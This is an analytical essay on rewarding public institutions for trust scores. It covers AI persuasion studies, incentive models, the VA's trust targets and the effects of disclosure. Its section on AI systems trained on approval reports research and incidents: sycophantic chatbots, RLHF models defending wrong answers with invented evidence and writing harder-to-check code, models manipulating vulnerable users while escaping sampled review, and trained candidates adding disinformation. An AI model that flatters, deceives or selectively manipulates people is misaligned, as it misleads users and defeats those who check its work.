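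People may also discount a message when they know that its source wants something from them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated two points or more. A simple label had little effect. People who use a chatbot on a ministry's own website already have something close to that advance warning, because they know it represents the ministry's interests.

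*Just the Facts* (2026) found the opposite in conversations about conspiracy theories. Participants who knew that the AI would try to change their minds still lowered their belief by about nine points out of 100, and the warning made no detectable difference. The AI was less persuasive when it was instructed to argue without evidence. Only 5.7% of the people who leaned towards a conspiracy theory then ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% under ordinary instructions.

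The two results may be compatible. Good evidence can settle whether a particular conspiracy took place, so the motive of whoever supplies it matters less. A policy has arguments on both sides, so a listener who knows that a chatbot is pushing one side can reasonably allow for the arguments it left out. Claims about institutions can be of either kind. Warning listeners about the chatbot's motive would probably do little to weaken its reply to a rumour that officials threw ballots away, but more to weaken its general case that the election authority is honest.

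Persuasion works differently for unfamiliar institutions, because someone with no opinion of an institution has nothing to weigh against what a chatbot tells them. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) created this situation in *Personalized to Persuade* by inventing a city threatened by floods. Their 407 participants read an expert group's recommendation to set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, decided whether to approve the money, and rated their confidence in the experts' assessment. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts using only opinions and no factual claims.

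Most people who had approved the money changed their minds after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Every participant talked to an assistant that disagreed with the experts, so some might have changed their minds anyway when asked a second time. The result still suggests that confidence in an unfamiliar body can be quite fragile.

### Trust in the assistant

Yazan and colleagues expected a friendly manner to make the assistant more persuasive by making people trust it. Some participants used a warm version that greeted them, praised their questions and used emojis, and others used a version that explained everything in terms of their job or hobbies. A third version did both, and a plain one did neither. The plain version was the most persuasive. Warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone, but the version with both was about as persuasive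 as the plain one. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, though neither feature worked by raising trust.

A government may therefore gain little by giving its chatbot a friendly personality. Trust in an assistant also differs from trust in the institution that runs it. A passport applicant might enjoy using the chatbot but still think the passport office is incompetent.

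Trust in the assistant also matters because people who believe it can pick up false beliefs about the institution. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people notice a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions.

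When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they adjusted well, following assistants that had always been right in 67% of cases and those that had always been wrong in 21%. Without this feedback, assistants that had always been wrong persuaded people in 48% of cases and those that had always been right in 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the beginning and stopped only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. They also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65% of the time).

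People seldom get such feedback about institutions. Somebody who asks a chatbot when the passport office will send a passport soon finds out whether the answer was right, but may never find out whether it was right about the reliability of unemployment figures or the courts' treatment of poor defendants. Trust scores already follow performance least closely on matters like these, and experience is least likely to correct undue trust in them, so this is where AI persuasion could raise undue trust the most.

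### Who would talk to a government's chatbot?

Nearly all of these experiments paid their participants, and an institution cannot pay the whole population to listen. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a psychologist who helped run several of the experiments, warns that chatbots persuade only people who engage with them. Even in the election study, 31% of the voters assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. Conversations in the 2026 contest with human experts typically lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people would spend discussing policy with a ministry.

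An institution might not need conversations to persuade people. A written article seemed to reduce belief in election rumours about as well as a chatbot, though too few people read the articles for a precise comparison. Argyle et al. also found that talking with an AI was not much more persuasive than reading a single general message. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Even on those figures, the short message has about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, and a government can include one in a letter it was already going to send.

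It is unclear whether people would accept such messages. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures how opinions change among people who have to sit through the message, and ignores whether they think it legitimate. A citizen who learned that a ministry had used AI to try to influence their opinion of it would have a new and fairly good reason to distrust the ministry.

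The public is already doubtful about governments' use of AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports answers to a new question in the 2025 Trust Survey, which asked respondents how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six good outcomes with AI. On average, 35% were not confident about any of the six, by far the most common result, and 22% were confident about five or six.

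| Outcome of government use of AI | Share who are confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where and how agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People are therefore more willing to believe that AI will make government competent than that governments will use it honestly and fairly. They have some grounds for doubting governments on this. The OECD cites the Netherlands, where authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud after an algorithm singled out people with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds. Many respondents do not hold these views firmly. Up to a quarter chose the middle of the scale or said they did not know, and only 40% thought they understood AI well enough to explain it to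 someone else.

People who trust their government tend to expect more from its use of AI, but this pattern doesn't hold across countries. More than 40% of people in Norway and Iceland, where trust is high, have little confidence in their government's use of AI. Scepticism is also higher among people with money worries and people who feel they may face discrimination, two groups that already trust the national government less. A government that wanted to raise its trust score with a chatbot would have the most to gain from these groups, but they are probably the least likely to use it or believe it.

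The OECD sees a different way for AI to raise trust, by improving the services themselves. Of the 200 government uses of AI it examined, 45 concerned the design and delivery of public services. People who are satisfied with administrative services are 5.4 percentage points more likely to trust the civil service, other things being equal, and 4.1 points more likely to trust their local government. These are correlations between survey answers and have the same weaknesses as the OECD's other "drivers". Still, applicants can check for themselves whether a benefit claim now takes two weeks instead of six. Officials could use the same language model to help clear a backlog of claims or to write to applicants and persuade them that six weeks is reasonable.

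## What happens to performance when an institution is rewarded for its trust score?

Suppose a government promises the head of a benefits office a bonus if the office's trust score rises. She could raise the score by processing claims faster or by using a persuasive chatbot, and her choice depends on how much each costs and how much each raises the score. A few lines of algebra show how her choice might change if persuasion became cheaper.

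### A small model

The model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real institution. An institution puts effort p into performance and effort c into persuasion. Its trust score is

T = p + kc

where k is how far a unit of persuasion moves the score, compared with a unit of performance. When k is 0.5, persuasion works half as well as real improvement. The head of the institution wants the highest score she can get and cares about nothing else.

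In the first version, both kinds of effort come out of one budget:

p² + c² = 100

The squares mean that each extra unit of either effort costs more than the one before, as the last few days cut from a waiting time usually do. The score is highest when c is k times p, which gives

p = 10 / √(1 + k²)  and  T = 10√(1 + k²)

In the second version, performance costs p²/2 and persuasion costs c²/2, and there is no fixed budget. The institution spends on each until another unit would cost more than it adds to the score. It therefore always chooses p = 1 and c = k, which gives a score of 1 + k².

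| | Performance (p) | Persuasion (c) | Trust score (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, k = 0.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| Shared budget, k = 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 22.4 |
| Separate costs, k = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Separate costs, k = 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If AI raises k from 0.5 to 2, the institution with a shared budget doubles its score and halves its performance. The institution with separate costs quadruples its score while its performance stays the same. (The two versions use different units, so only the changes within each are meaningful.)

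The results differ because persuasion takes resources from performance only when the two share a budget. With a shared budget, time a manager spends on messages is lost to claims, and the more powerful the messages are, the less reason she has to spend time on claims. With separate costs, the ministry's press office can buy a better chatbot without taking anybody off claims, so the ministry has as much reason as before to process claims quickly. A real institution is probably somewhere between the two. Its press office may have its own staff and money, but its director still has to divide limited time between persuasion and performance.

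The model leaves out a lot, including that most people who run hospitals or courts care about more than their scores, and that bad work often comes to light eventually. The rise in k from 0.5 to 2 is also much larger than any experiment on trust would justify, since a factual chatbot moved Americans' confidence in the national vote count by less than 0.2 points out of ten. The model is useful for showing which way an institution would move, and that its score can rise while its performance stays flat or falls.

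### Rewarding one task out of several

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a bonus for the measurable one draws effort away from the rest. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when good measures of output exist and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. The paper's best-known example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and spends less time on curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

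Their argument applies to trust scores even if nobody uses propaganda. The public notices some parts of an institution's performance, such as a short queue or a polite receptionist, but not others, such as infection control or the accuracy of an unemployment figure. Rewarding trust mostly rewards the parts the public notices. Without deceiving anyone, a hospital could respond by moving nurses from the sterilising room to the front desk, which would make it more pleasant but also more dangerous.

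A second theory concerns what an outsider can learn from the score. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes people or organisations that differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can make themselves look better. As the stakes rise, what they do reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

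A simplified example shows why. If nothing depended on the score, a careful hospital would score 6 and a slick one 4. Persuasion is twice as effective for the slick hospital (k = 2) as for the careful one (k = 1). A point on the score is worth w to each hospital, and an amount c of persuasion costs c²/2, as before. Each hospital then chooses c = wk, which adds wk² to its score.

| Value of a point (w) | Careful hospital | Slick hospital |
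|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |

Neither hospital's care changes anywhere in the table, but when the stakes are high, a patient who picks the hospital with the higher score ends up in the worse one. This happens because k differs between the hospitals. If persuasion worked equally well for both, their scores would rise by the same amount and the careful hospital would stay two points ahead.

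This makes the effect of AI harder to predict than the first model suggests. If every hospital can rent the same chatbot, hospitals might differ less in their ability to game trust scores, and the scores could become better guides than they are now, when some hospitals have talented press officers and others have none. But in Alon-Barkat's experiment with the Israeli environment ministry, the ministry's symbols raised trust in its weak plans about three times as much as in its strong ones. If AI persuasion also works best for poor performers, chatbots would narrow the gap in trust scores between good and bad institutions even if all of them have one.

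Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. A minister who reads a trust survey of hospitals privately may learn something from it. If she publishes the results as a league table, hospitals have more reason to work on their scores, and she may learn less from the survey.

### The Department of Veterans Affairs

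The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, once made a trust score a formal target. According to VA's *Veteran Customer Experience* (2019), the goal was to raise the share of its users who agreed with the statement "I trust VA to fulfill our country's commitment to Veterans" from 67% in September 2017 to 90% two years later.

The score reached 72%. It had risen by seven points in the year to July 2017, but it rose by only six more in the next two years, while VA was working towards the target. The rise slowed even though VA trained more than 85,000 employees in dealing with patients and stationed "Red Coat Ambassadors" at hospital entrances. The ambassadors show how hard it can be to separate p from c in practice. They provide a service by helping patients find the right clinic, but they also give a good first impression, which may influence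 patients' opinions of treatment the ambassadors have no part in.

The trust score also depends on the wording of the question. In October 2019, 88% of people who had just had an outpatient appointment said they trusted VA's outpatient care, 16 points more than the share who trusted VA to fulfil the country's commitment to veterans. Patients can judge an appointment by what happened in it, but the question about the country's commitment also brings in pensions, wars and whoever is president, which hospital managers can do little about.

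The score has since risen further. VA (2024) reported a record 80.4% early that year, and VA gives the same figure for January to June 2026. VA (2026) also announced a record 82% in a bulletin.

Independent evidence suggests that a high score is at least partly deserved. *Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2023) studied veterans aged 65 and over who could go either to a VA hospital or to a private one at public expense. Because sicker people may prefer one kind of hospital, the study compared similar patients whose destination depended partly on which ambulance company picked them up, since different companies tend to use different hospitals. Going to a VA hospital cut the risk of death within 28 days by 46%, or 4.5 percentage points, and cost 21% less. However, the study compared VA with other hospitals, not with itself before and after the trust target.

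Waiting times improved as well. *Comparison of Wait Times for New Patients* found that VA's waits in 15 large cities were about the same as private hospitals' in 2014 and shorter by 2017. *Veterans Health Administration (VA) vs. Non-VA Healthcare Quality*, a review of the research, reports that the average VA wait fell from 22.5 days to 17.6. This happened before the trust target, so the target cannot have caused it, though shorter waits may have caused some of the early rise in trust. On access more broadly, the review found that VA did better than other providers in four studies, equally well in three and worse in four.

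VA hospitals' latest official ratings are good. The agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, gives hospitals between one and five stars. VA (2026) reports that 67% of rated VA hospitals had four or five stars in 2023, 58% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 78% in 2026. The trust score was as high in 2024 as in 2026, even though the share of highly rated hospitals was 20 points lower. The stars are not fully separate from the trust score, because they cover patient experience as well as deaths, safety, readmissions and timely care, according to MyChesCo's *VA Hospitals Earn High Marks in Federal Quality Ratings*. Much of the data behind the stars is also more than a year old.

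That delay matters because VA has recently lost many of its staff. Partnership for Public Service's *VA politicization comes at veterans' expense* (2026), a critical analysis by a government-reform nonprofit, counts nearly 30,000 fewer employees than in December 2024, including nearly 2,000 fewer doctors and more than 3,000 fewer nurses. It also cites inspectors' reports of clinics turning away new patients. *OIG Report of Veterans Health Administration's Responses on Severe Occupational Staffing Shortages* (2026), from VA's inspector general, lists 4,712 severe shortages reported by the department's 139 health facilities, with at least one at each. The inspector general did not check the facilities' answers. Heckman's *VA's reported staffing challenges in healthcare facilities hit 7-year high* (2026) points out that a shortage here means a job is hard to fill, not necessarily that it is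 empty.

A fall in staff on that scale could be expected to lower trust, but the score has not moved. Perhaps care hasn't suffered much. Mission Roll Call's *VA performance improves as concerns over cuts fade, survey finds* describes a 2026 poll by a veterans' group in which 38% of veterans said that VA's performance had improved over the past year and 17% said that it had worsened. Party loyalty may also have kept the score up, since American veterans lean Republican and a Republican became president in January 2025. Or the trust survey may miss veterans whom clinics turned away, because VA sends it to people who have recently used its services.

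Marion VA, a hospital system that serves about 42,000 veterans around southern Illinois, shows how this can happen. In *Strengthening Veteran Trust in Outpatient & Primary Care*, its patient experience officer, Rich, reports an outpatient trust score of 94.61% and national recognition as one of the ten most improved facilities. Some of the work behind these results sounds like real improvement. Staff now go through each patient's medicines before or during a visit and give every patient clear written instructions afterwards. The hospital also ran a flyer campaign called "Strive for 5". Rich describes it as an invitation to give feedback, but 5 is also the top mark on VA's trust scale.

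The inspector general visited Marion in April 2026. *VA Inspectors Document Staffing Fallout and Delayed Community Care* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times about the resulting report, says that the hospital was taking longer than the seven days VA allows to schedule care with outside doctors, and that 15 jobs in the office responsible were vacant. Marion's outpatient score doesn't cover this work because it comes from people who have just had an appointment at VA, so the score and the inspection can both be accurate. A manager whose only goal was to raise the score would have good reason to fill a vacancy in the outpatient clinic before one in the office that schedules outside care.

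VA's experience doesn't fit the bleakest version of the model well. Its trust score rose mostly while care was good or improving, and a formal target backed by a great deal of effort moved the score very little. That suggests k was low for VA in 2019. The flat score since 2024 is more worrying, because it would probably be flat whether or not losing staff was harming the people VA failed to see.

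### A trust question for the whole government

Other American agencies now ask a version of VA's question. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, sets the rules for 37 "high impact service providers", such as the tax office and airport security, in Section 280 of Circular A-11. OMB's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2024) required these providers to survey people, generally within 48 hours of an interaction, and to ask first whether they trusted the agency to deliver on its mission. The standard answer choices were a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

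OMB suggested ways to adapt the wording. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which searches passengers at airports, could ask people who had just been searched whether they trusted it to keep travellers safe. Passengers know whether the queue was short and the officer polite, but not how many weapons the scanners miss. If TSA's managers tried to raise this score, they could do so by searching people faster and less thoroughly. This is a pure case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, because officers must divide the same time between the task passengers notice and the important one.

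Another official page, *Requirements for transforming federal customer experience and service delivery*, includes a different question, which is whether the interaction "increased my trust in" the provider. This at least ties the answer to a specific interaction. But a person who already trusted the agency completely would have to say no, so an agency with an excellent reputation could score badly.

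The 2024 rules also include a sensible safeguard, which is a follow-up to the first question asking what made the difference, with options such as whether the person's need was met and whether the process was easy. Agencies can learn from the answers what to fix, which they can't learn from a percentage. OMB's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025) keeps the surveys and still treats customer experience measures as equal in importance to financial and operational ones, though it leaves the exact wording of the questions to separate guidance.

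Good results bring some rewards. *What is the Trust in Major Government Service Providers dashboard?* describes a public website that shows which services meet a trust benchmark. *Federal Customer Experience* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 22 of the 37 providers included measures of customer experience in senior executives' performance plans. The same number collected data on how long their chosen services took to complete. The other 15 did not report doing so, even though time is one of the easiest parts of performance to measure. An executive at one of those 15 may know how people feel about a service without knowing how long it takes.

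GAO also found that OMB could not tell whether services were getting better, because it had never defined how much improvement it wanted. Agencies are thus under mild pressure to raise their trust scores, and nobody has shown that this pressure has led them to neglect other work.

### Highly rated professors and satisfied patients

To see what a reward for approval would encourage, researchers need a measure of performance that doesn't depend on opinion. Universities can sometimes use students' results in a follow-on course to measure how well the first course was taught. Scott Carrell and James West used this measure in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), a study of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random in its compulsory courses, and everyone on a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam. Differences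 in results between classes therefore reflect the teaching rather than which students were in each class.

Professors who were better at raising marks in their own course got higher ratings from their students, but those students did worse in the more advanced courses that followed. Less experienced professors tended to show this pattern, while students of more experienced and better qualified professors tended to do less well at first and better later. Carrell and West could not observe the classrooms, but they suggest that the popular professors may have taught more narrowly to the exam and the others for deeper understanding, which is harder work but helps students later.

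Students judged the popular professors partly on something real, the marks they had just received, and couldn't know how they would cope with next year's mathematics, so the professors were not deceiving anyone. *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) similarly found that teachers at Bocconi University in Milan received worse ratings when their students did better in later courses. Both studies show that a university that promoted professors on their ratings would often promote the wrong ones in these courses. Because neither study changed what professors were paid for, they don't show how far professors would change their teaching to win promotion.

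A better-known study of patients found a more alarming result, but its evidence is weaker. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Joshua Fenton and colleagues analysed a national survey of about 52,000 American adults, who rated how well their doctors listened, explained things and showed respect. The most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and were more likely to be admitted to hospital. The most satisfied patients also had a 26% higher risk of death over an average of nearly four years, with a plausible range from 5% to 53%. The researchers adjusted for age, income, illnesses and how healthy people said they were.

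One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. If so, rewarding doctors for satisfaction could kill people. But patients were not randomly assigned to doctors who satisfied them. Seriously ill people see their doctors more often and may receive more attention and kindness, and a survey can easily miss how ill they are.

Xu and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association Between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, using the same national survey. They separated deaths that good medical care can often prevent from deaths that it cannot. The link between satisfaction and death appeared among the deaths that medicine could do little about, whereas it should have been clear among preventable deaths if pleasing patients led to bad medicine. More than half of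 the patients also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so it is odd that a single answer would predict death several years later.

Glickman and colleagues (2010) found the opposite association. Among 25 American hospitals, those with more satisfied heart attack patients had fewer deaths among those patients, even after allowing for how well the hospitals followed clinical guidelines. Patients may notice things that a checklist leaves out, such as whether nurses come when someone calls. On balance, Fenton and colleagues' result is poor evidence that satisfaction harms patients. The sickest patients may be more satisfied because they get the most attention. The Air Force Academy assigned students to professors at random, which rules out any similar explanation for the professors' ratings, so that evidence deserves more weight.

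Medicare, which has rewarded hospitals for patients' survey answers since 2012, faced this uncertainty over pain treatment. Its survey asked whether staff had done everything they could to control the patient's pain. Doctors complained that this pressured them to prescribe opioids, which were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. In 2016 Medicare decided to stop counting the pain questions towards hospitals' payments, although it said it knew of no research linking the scores to prescribing.

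### AI systems trained on approval

Developers of AI chatbots reward approval far more directly than any hospital does. After a language model has learned to write, they usually train it further with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. In this case, p is correct and useful content, and c is flattery or false confidence. The chatbot has no career incentives, but training strengthens whatever raises the rating, including c if raters fall for it.

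In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and agreed with users' doubts, anger and delusions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

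A few expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. OpenAI released the model because of these results and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, and it promised to add one that did. Like a hospital with a high trust score that doesn't track infections, OpenAI had measured approval well but missed an important part of performance.

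In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with human feedback on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and by 18 for the programs. Without being told to, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that were harder to check.

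This matches the version of the model with separate costs, in which the score rises while performance stays flat. Discrimination also fell, since people became worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The researchers deliberately gave the judges little time, and judges with a whole afternoon would have caught more mistakes. But few users spend an afternoon checking a chatbot's answer, and citizens spend even less time checking a ministry's work.

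Training on feedback can also teach a model which users to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, only some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when the easily manipulated users made up 2% of the total, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Someone who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have missed the manipulation.

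A later experiment is closer to the case of an institution that wants public support. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media writers. In the election task, training raised the candidates' vote share by 4.9% and disinformation in their statements by 22.3%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The voters and the disinformation detector were also AI models, so the exact figures may not carry over to people. The direction is the same as in the experiments with human judges.

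These systems could bring the problem back to institutions. A ministry that trained a chatbot on citizens' ratings of trust would reward persuasion through both its managers' bonuses and the chatbot's training. Even if the managers wanted only a helpful assistant that people trust and did not intend to mislead anyone, the chatbot might learn to flatter people and present facts selectively.

### When a trust target improves the work

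There is a respectable case for trust targets. Public bodies often have no competitors and lose nothing when they treat people badly. If somebody important cares about the score, managers have a reason to ask what the public finds slow, rude or confusing, and fixing those problems may be the quickest way to raise the score.

In the model, rewarding the score can improve performance under certain conditions. In the version with separate costs, suppose the institution would put one unit of effort into performance from professional pride alone, and a new bonus makes each point on the score worth w. It then chooses p = 1 + w and c = wk. With no bonus, performance and the score are both 1. With w = 1 and k = 0.5, performance doubles to 2 and the score rises to 2.25. With k = 2, performance still doubles, but the score rises to 6. The bonus improves performance in both cases, but in the second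 the score greatly overstates the improvement.

With a shared budget, the effect of a trust target depends on how the institution was using that budget before. If it had wasted half, a target could put that half to use, some of it on better work. If it had already spent everything on performance, a target can only lower performance, from p = 10 to 8.9 when k is 0.5 and to 4.5 when k is 2. A trust target therefore makes more sense for a complacent office with time to spare than for a dedicated, overworked one.

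The value of k also matters, and it is lowest where users can judge a service for themselves. An advertisement about short forms, for example, would not persuade a farmer who is filling out a long one. The Department of Agriculture's direct farm loans are one service among the 37 federal providers. According to GAO, the department put the loan application online, cut it from 29 pages to 13 and reduced the average time to complete it by about half. GAO doesn't say that the trust question caused this change, but it is the kind of improvement that the customer experience rules are meant to encourage.

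An institution can also set targets for its work as well as for trust. VA did so in its *FY24-25 Priority Goals* (2024). For disability claims, it aimed to raise the trust score by at least one point, a far more modest aim than its earlier 90%. It also wanted the share of veterans who finish an online application in a single session to rise from 50% to at least 70%. For health care, it set maximum waiting times of 20 days for primary care and 28 days for specialists. If the trust score had risen while these figures got worse, VA would have had reason to doubt the score.

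Targets for the work itself can also produce misleading figures. In 2014, VA's inspector general examined the records of 226 veterans who had waited for a first primary care appointment in Phoenix, Arizona. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days, but the true average was 115. Staff had kept many veterans off the official waiting list at a time when managers' appraisals depended partly on short waits. Inspectors found the discrepancy by checking the reported waits against appointment records, but they have no similar record for checking a veteran's answer to a trust question.

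Another option, suggested by Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, is to run the survey without paying anyone for the result. VA gets some of its most useful information this way. Since 2018 it has used AI to search survey comments for signs of suicidal thoughts, homelessness or other crises, and by late 2019 this had led staff to intervene early for 1,652 veterans. The comments would have been just as useful without VA's 90% target, and perhaps more so, since a hospital trying to get high ratings has less reason to welcome low ones.

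## Does honesty about failings raise trust or lower it?

A hospital that pays its managers for a high trust score gives them a reason to keep quiet about its failures, unless admitting failures makes patients trust it more. Much official advice assumes that it does, or at least that people come to trust trustworthy institutions.

*Trustworthy Public Communication* (Smillie and Scharfbillig, 2024), from the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, advises people who write websites, press releases and public notices for governments. It says their main goal should be to build and keep public trust by being trustworthy at all times. They should decide at the start whether they want to inform people or change their behaviour, and tell the public which it is. They should also admit what they do not know, because confident statements damage trust when events later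 contradict them.

Smillie and Scharfbillig call trust in a government that ignores its citizens "credulous" and consider distrust of such a government legitimate. They also compare trust in governments with the World Bank's ratings of how well countries are governed, and find that better-governed democracies tend to have more trusted governments. They find no such relationship among autocracies.

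That is encouraging for democracies, but a comparison between countries cannot show what happens to a ministry that publishes its mistakes. Smillie and Scharfbillig held focus groups with 98 people in nine countries, who asked for complete information without spin. These cannot show it either, because someone may want to hear about a failure and still think less of the ministry that failed.

The advice also treats trust as the goal and trustworthiness as the means, so a communicator who found that trustworthiness worked badly might try something else.

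### Hyde's transparency paradox

Byron Hyde, a philosopher of science at the universities of Bristol and Bangor, argues that honesty about failings often lowers trust. *Lying increases trust in science* (Hyde, 2025) starts from a "transparency paradox". Trust in science requires openness, including sharing data, reporting failed experiments and disclosing who paid for the work. Yet openness about science, medicine and government can reduce trust in them.

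Hyde's explanation is that openness about good news raises trust, while openness about bad news lowers it. An institution that wanted as much trust as possible would therefore make sure it had only good news to report. Since real institutions have failings, it might have to lie to do so.

The temptation to lie is greatest when the public would misunderstand the truth. Some people wrongly think that good scientists never have conflicts of interest, so a scientist might hide a harmless one to keep trust they deserve. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* calls this a "noble lie" but says that most people think such lying is wrong. Hyde doesn't recommend lying either, and considers it a serious problem that lying is currently the best way to raise trust.

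There is nothing paradoxical about bad news lowering trust, since people who respond to evidence should react that way. The real disagreement is over how much credit they give for honesty. An admission has two effects:

change in trust = credit for candour − cost of the news

The Joint Research Centre's advice works best if institutions usually gain more trust by admitting a failing than they lose over the failing itself, and Hyde thinks they usually don't. The gain should be small for an institution that people already assumed was honest, and there should be none when somebody else reveals the failing.

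### Payments to American doctors

Hyde's best evidence is a study of a law that made drug and medical device companies report their payments to American doctors. The government first put the national figures online on 30 September 2014. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) analyses surveys, taken around that date and again two years later, of 1,388 adults who had kept the same doctor. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont had already published such payments, so the 144 people who lived there were the comparison group.

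Respondents rated their trust in their own doctor from 5 to 25. Compared with the three states, trust in the rest of the country fell by 0.56 points from an average of 20.5, or about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points. The comparison group is small, and anything else that affected trust differently in those three states could have distorted the result.

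Only about 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had received payments, so trust fell in doctors who had taken money and probably also in doctors who had not. Kanter and colleagues find this troubling. The loss of trust is unfair to the unpaid doctors, but their patients are not necessarily wrong to trust them less.

Suppose patients would rate a doctor 22 if they knew the doctor took no payments, and 18 if they knew the doctor did. Patients who believe that 30% of doctors take payments, but don't know whether their own doctor does, should rate their doctor 20.8. If they learn that the true share is 65%, they should lower the rating to 19.4. Doctors who take no payments lose the same 1.4 points as those who do, even though patients have reasoned correctly. If patients then looked up their own doctors, ratings would rise to 22 for doctors who take no payments and fall to 18 for those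 who do, while the average stayed at 19.4.

The 65% is realistic, since about that share of Americans in the survey saw a doctor who had received payments. The other numbers are invented, but respondents who knew that their doctor had received nothing did give ratings 1.56 points higher than those who didn't know. (They were a very small group, and may have liked their doctors more to begin with.) The disclosure failed mainly because it told patients about doctors in general, which didn't help them tell whether their own doctor had been paid.

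The fall in trust was probably partly justified and partly an overreaction, though the survey can't show how much of it was each. *Physicians payment in the United States between 2014 and 2018* notes that payments from companies can influence what doctors prescribe, and Kanter and colleagues accept that some doctors may deserve less trust because of these payments. But the median doctor in the 2015 data received $201 that year, while newspapers wrote about the few who had received very large sums.

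Disclosure may have improved doctors' conduct while trust was falling. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that orthopaedic surgeons received more payments after the law, mostly food and drink, but the median payment was smaller. If smaller gifts influence surgeons less, the surgeons became a little more trustworthy.

The study is weaker evidence about honesty than Hyde (2026) suggests in *Political polarization of trust in science*. Companies reported the payments and a government website published them, so the doctors had no chance to earn credit for candour. Hyde wrongly describes the law as requiring doctors to disclose conflicts of interest to their patients. Kanter and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether patients would react differently if they heard the same facts from the doctor.

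### Leaked emails and laboratory animals

Another of Hyde's examples is Climategate. In November 2009, somebody published more than a thousand hacked emails and documents from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics accused the unit's scientists of manipulating data to exaggerate global warming.

*Extract from Chapter 50 Climategate* (2013) cites an American poll from six weeks later. Just over half of respondents had followed the story. Of these, 47% said the story had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and slightly more said they trusted climate scientists less. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the pollsters asked people how their views had changed. Someone who had never believed in global warming could easily say that the emails had made them more certain.

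People who concluded that the planet wasn't warming were wrong, since the evidence for warming came from many research groups and official inquiries found no fabrication. But people who thought less of the scientists' openness had a point. *Openness can repair Climategate damage* (Corbyn, 2009) reported that the emails showed a lack of cooperation with requests for information, and a 2010 review that cleared the scientists of dishonesty criticised them for this. Besides climate sceptics, the critics included environmentalists, the editor of the *Lancet* and the British government's chief scientific adviser, according to *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (Raman and Pearce, 2020).

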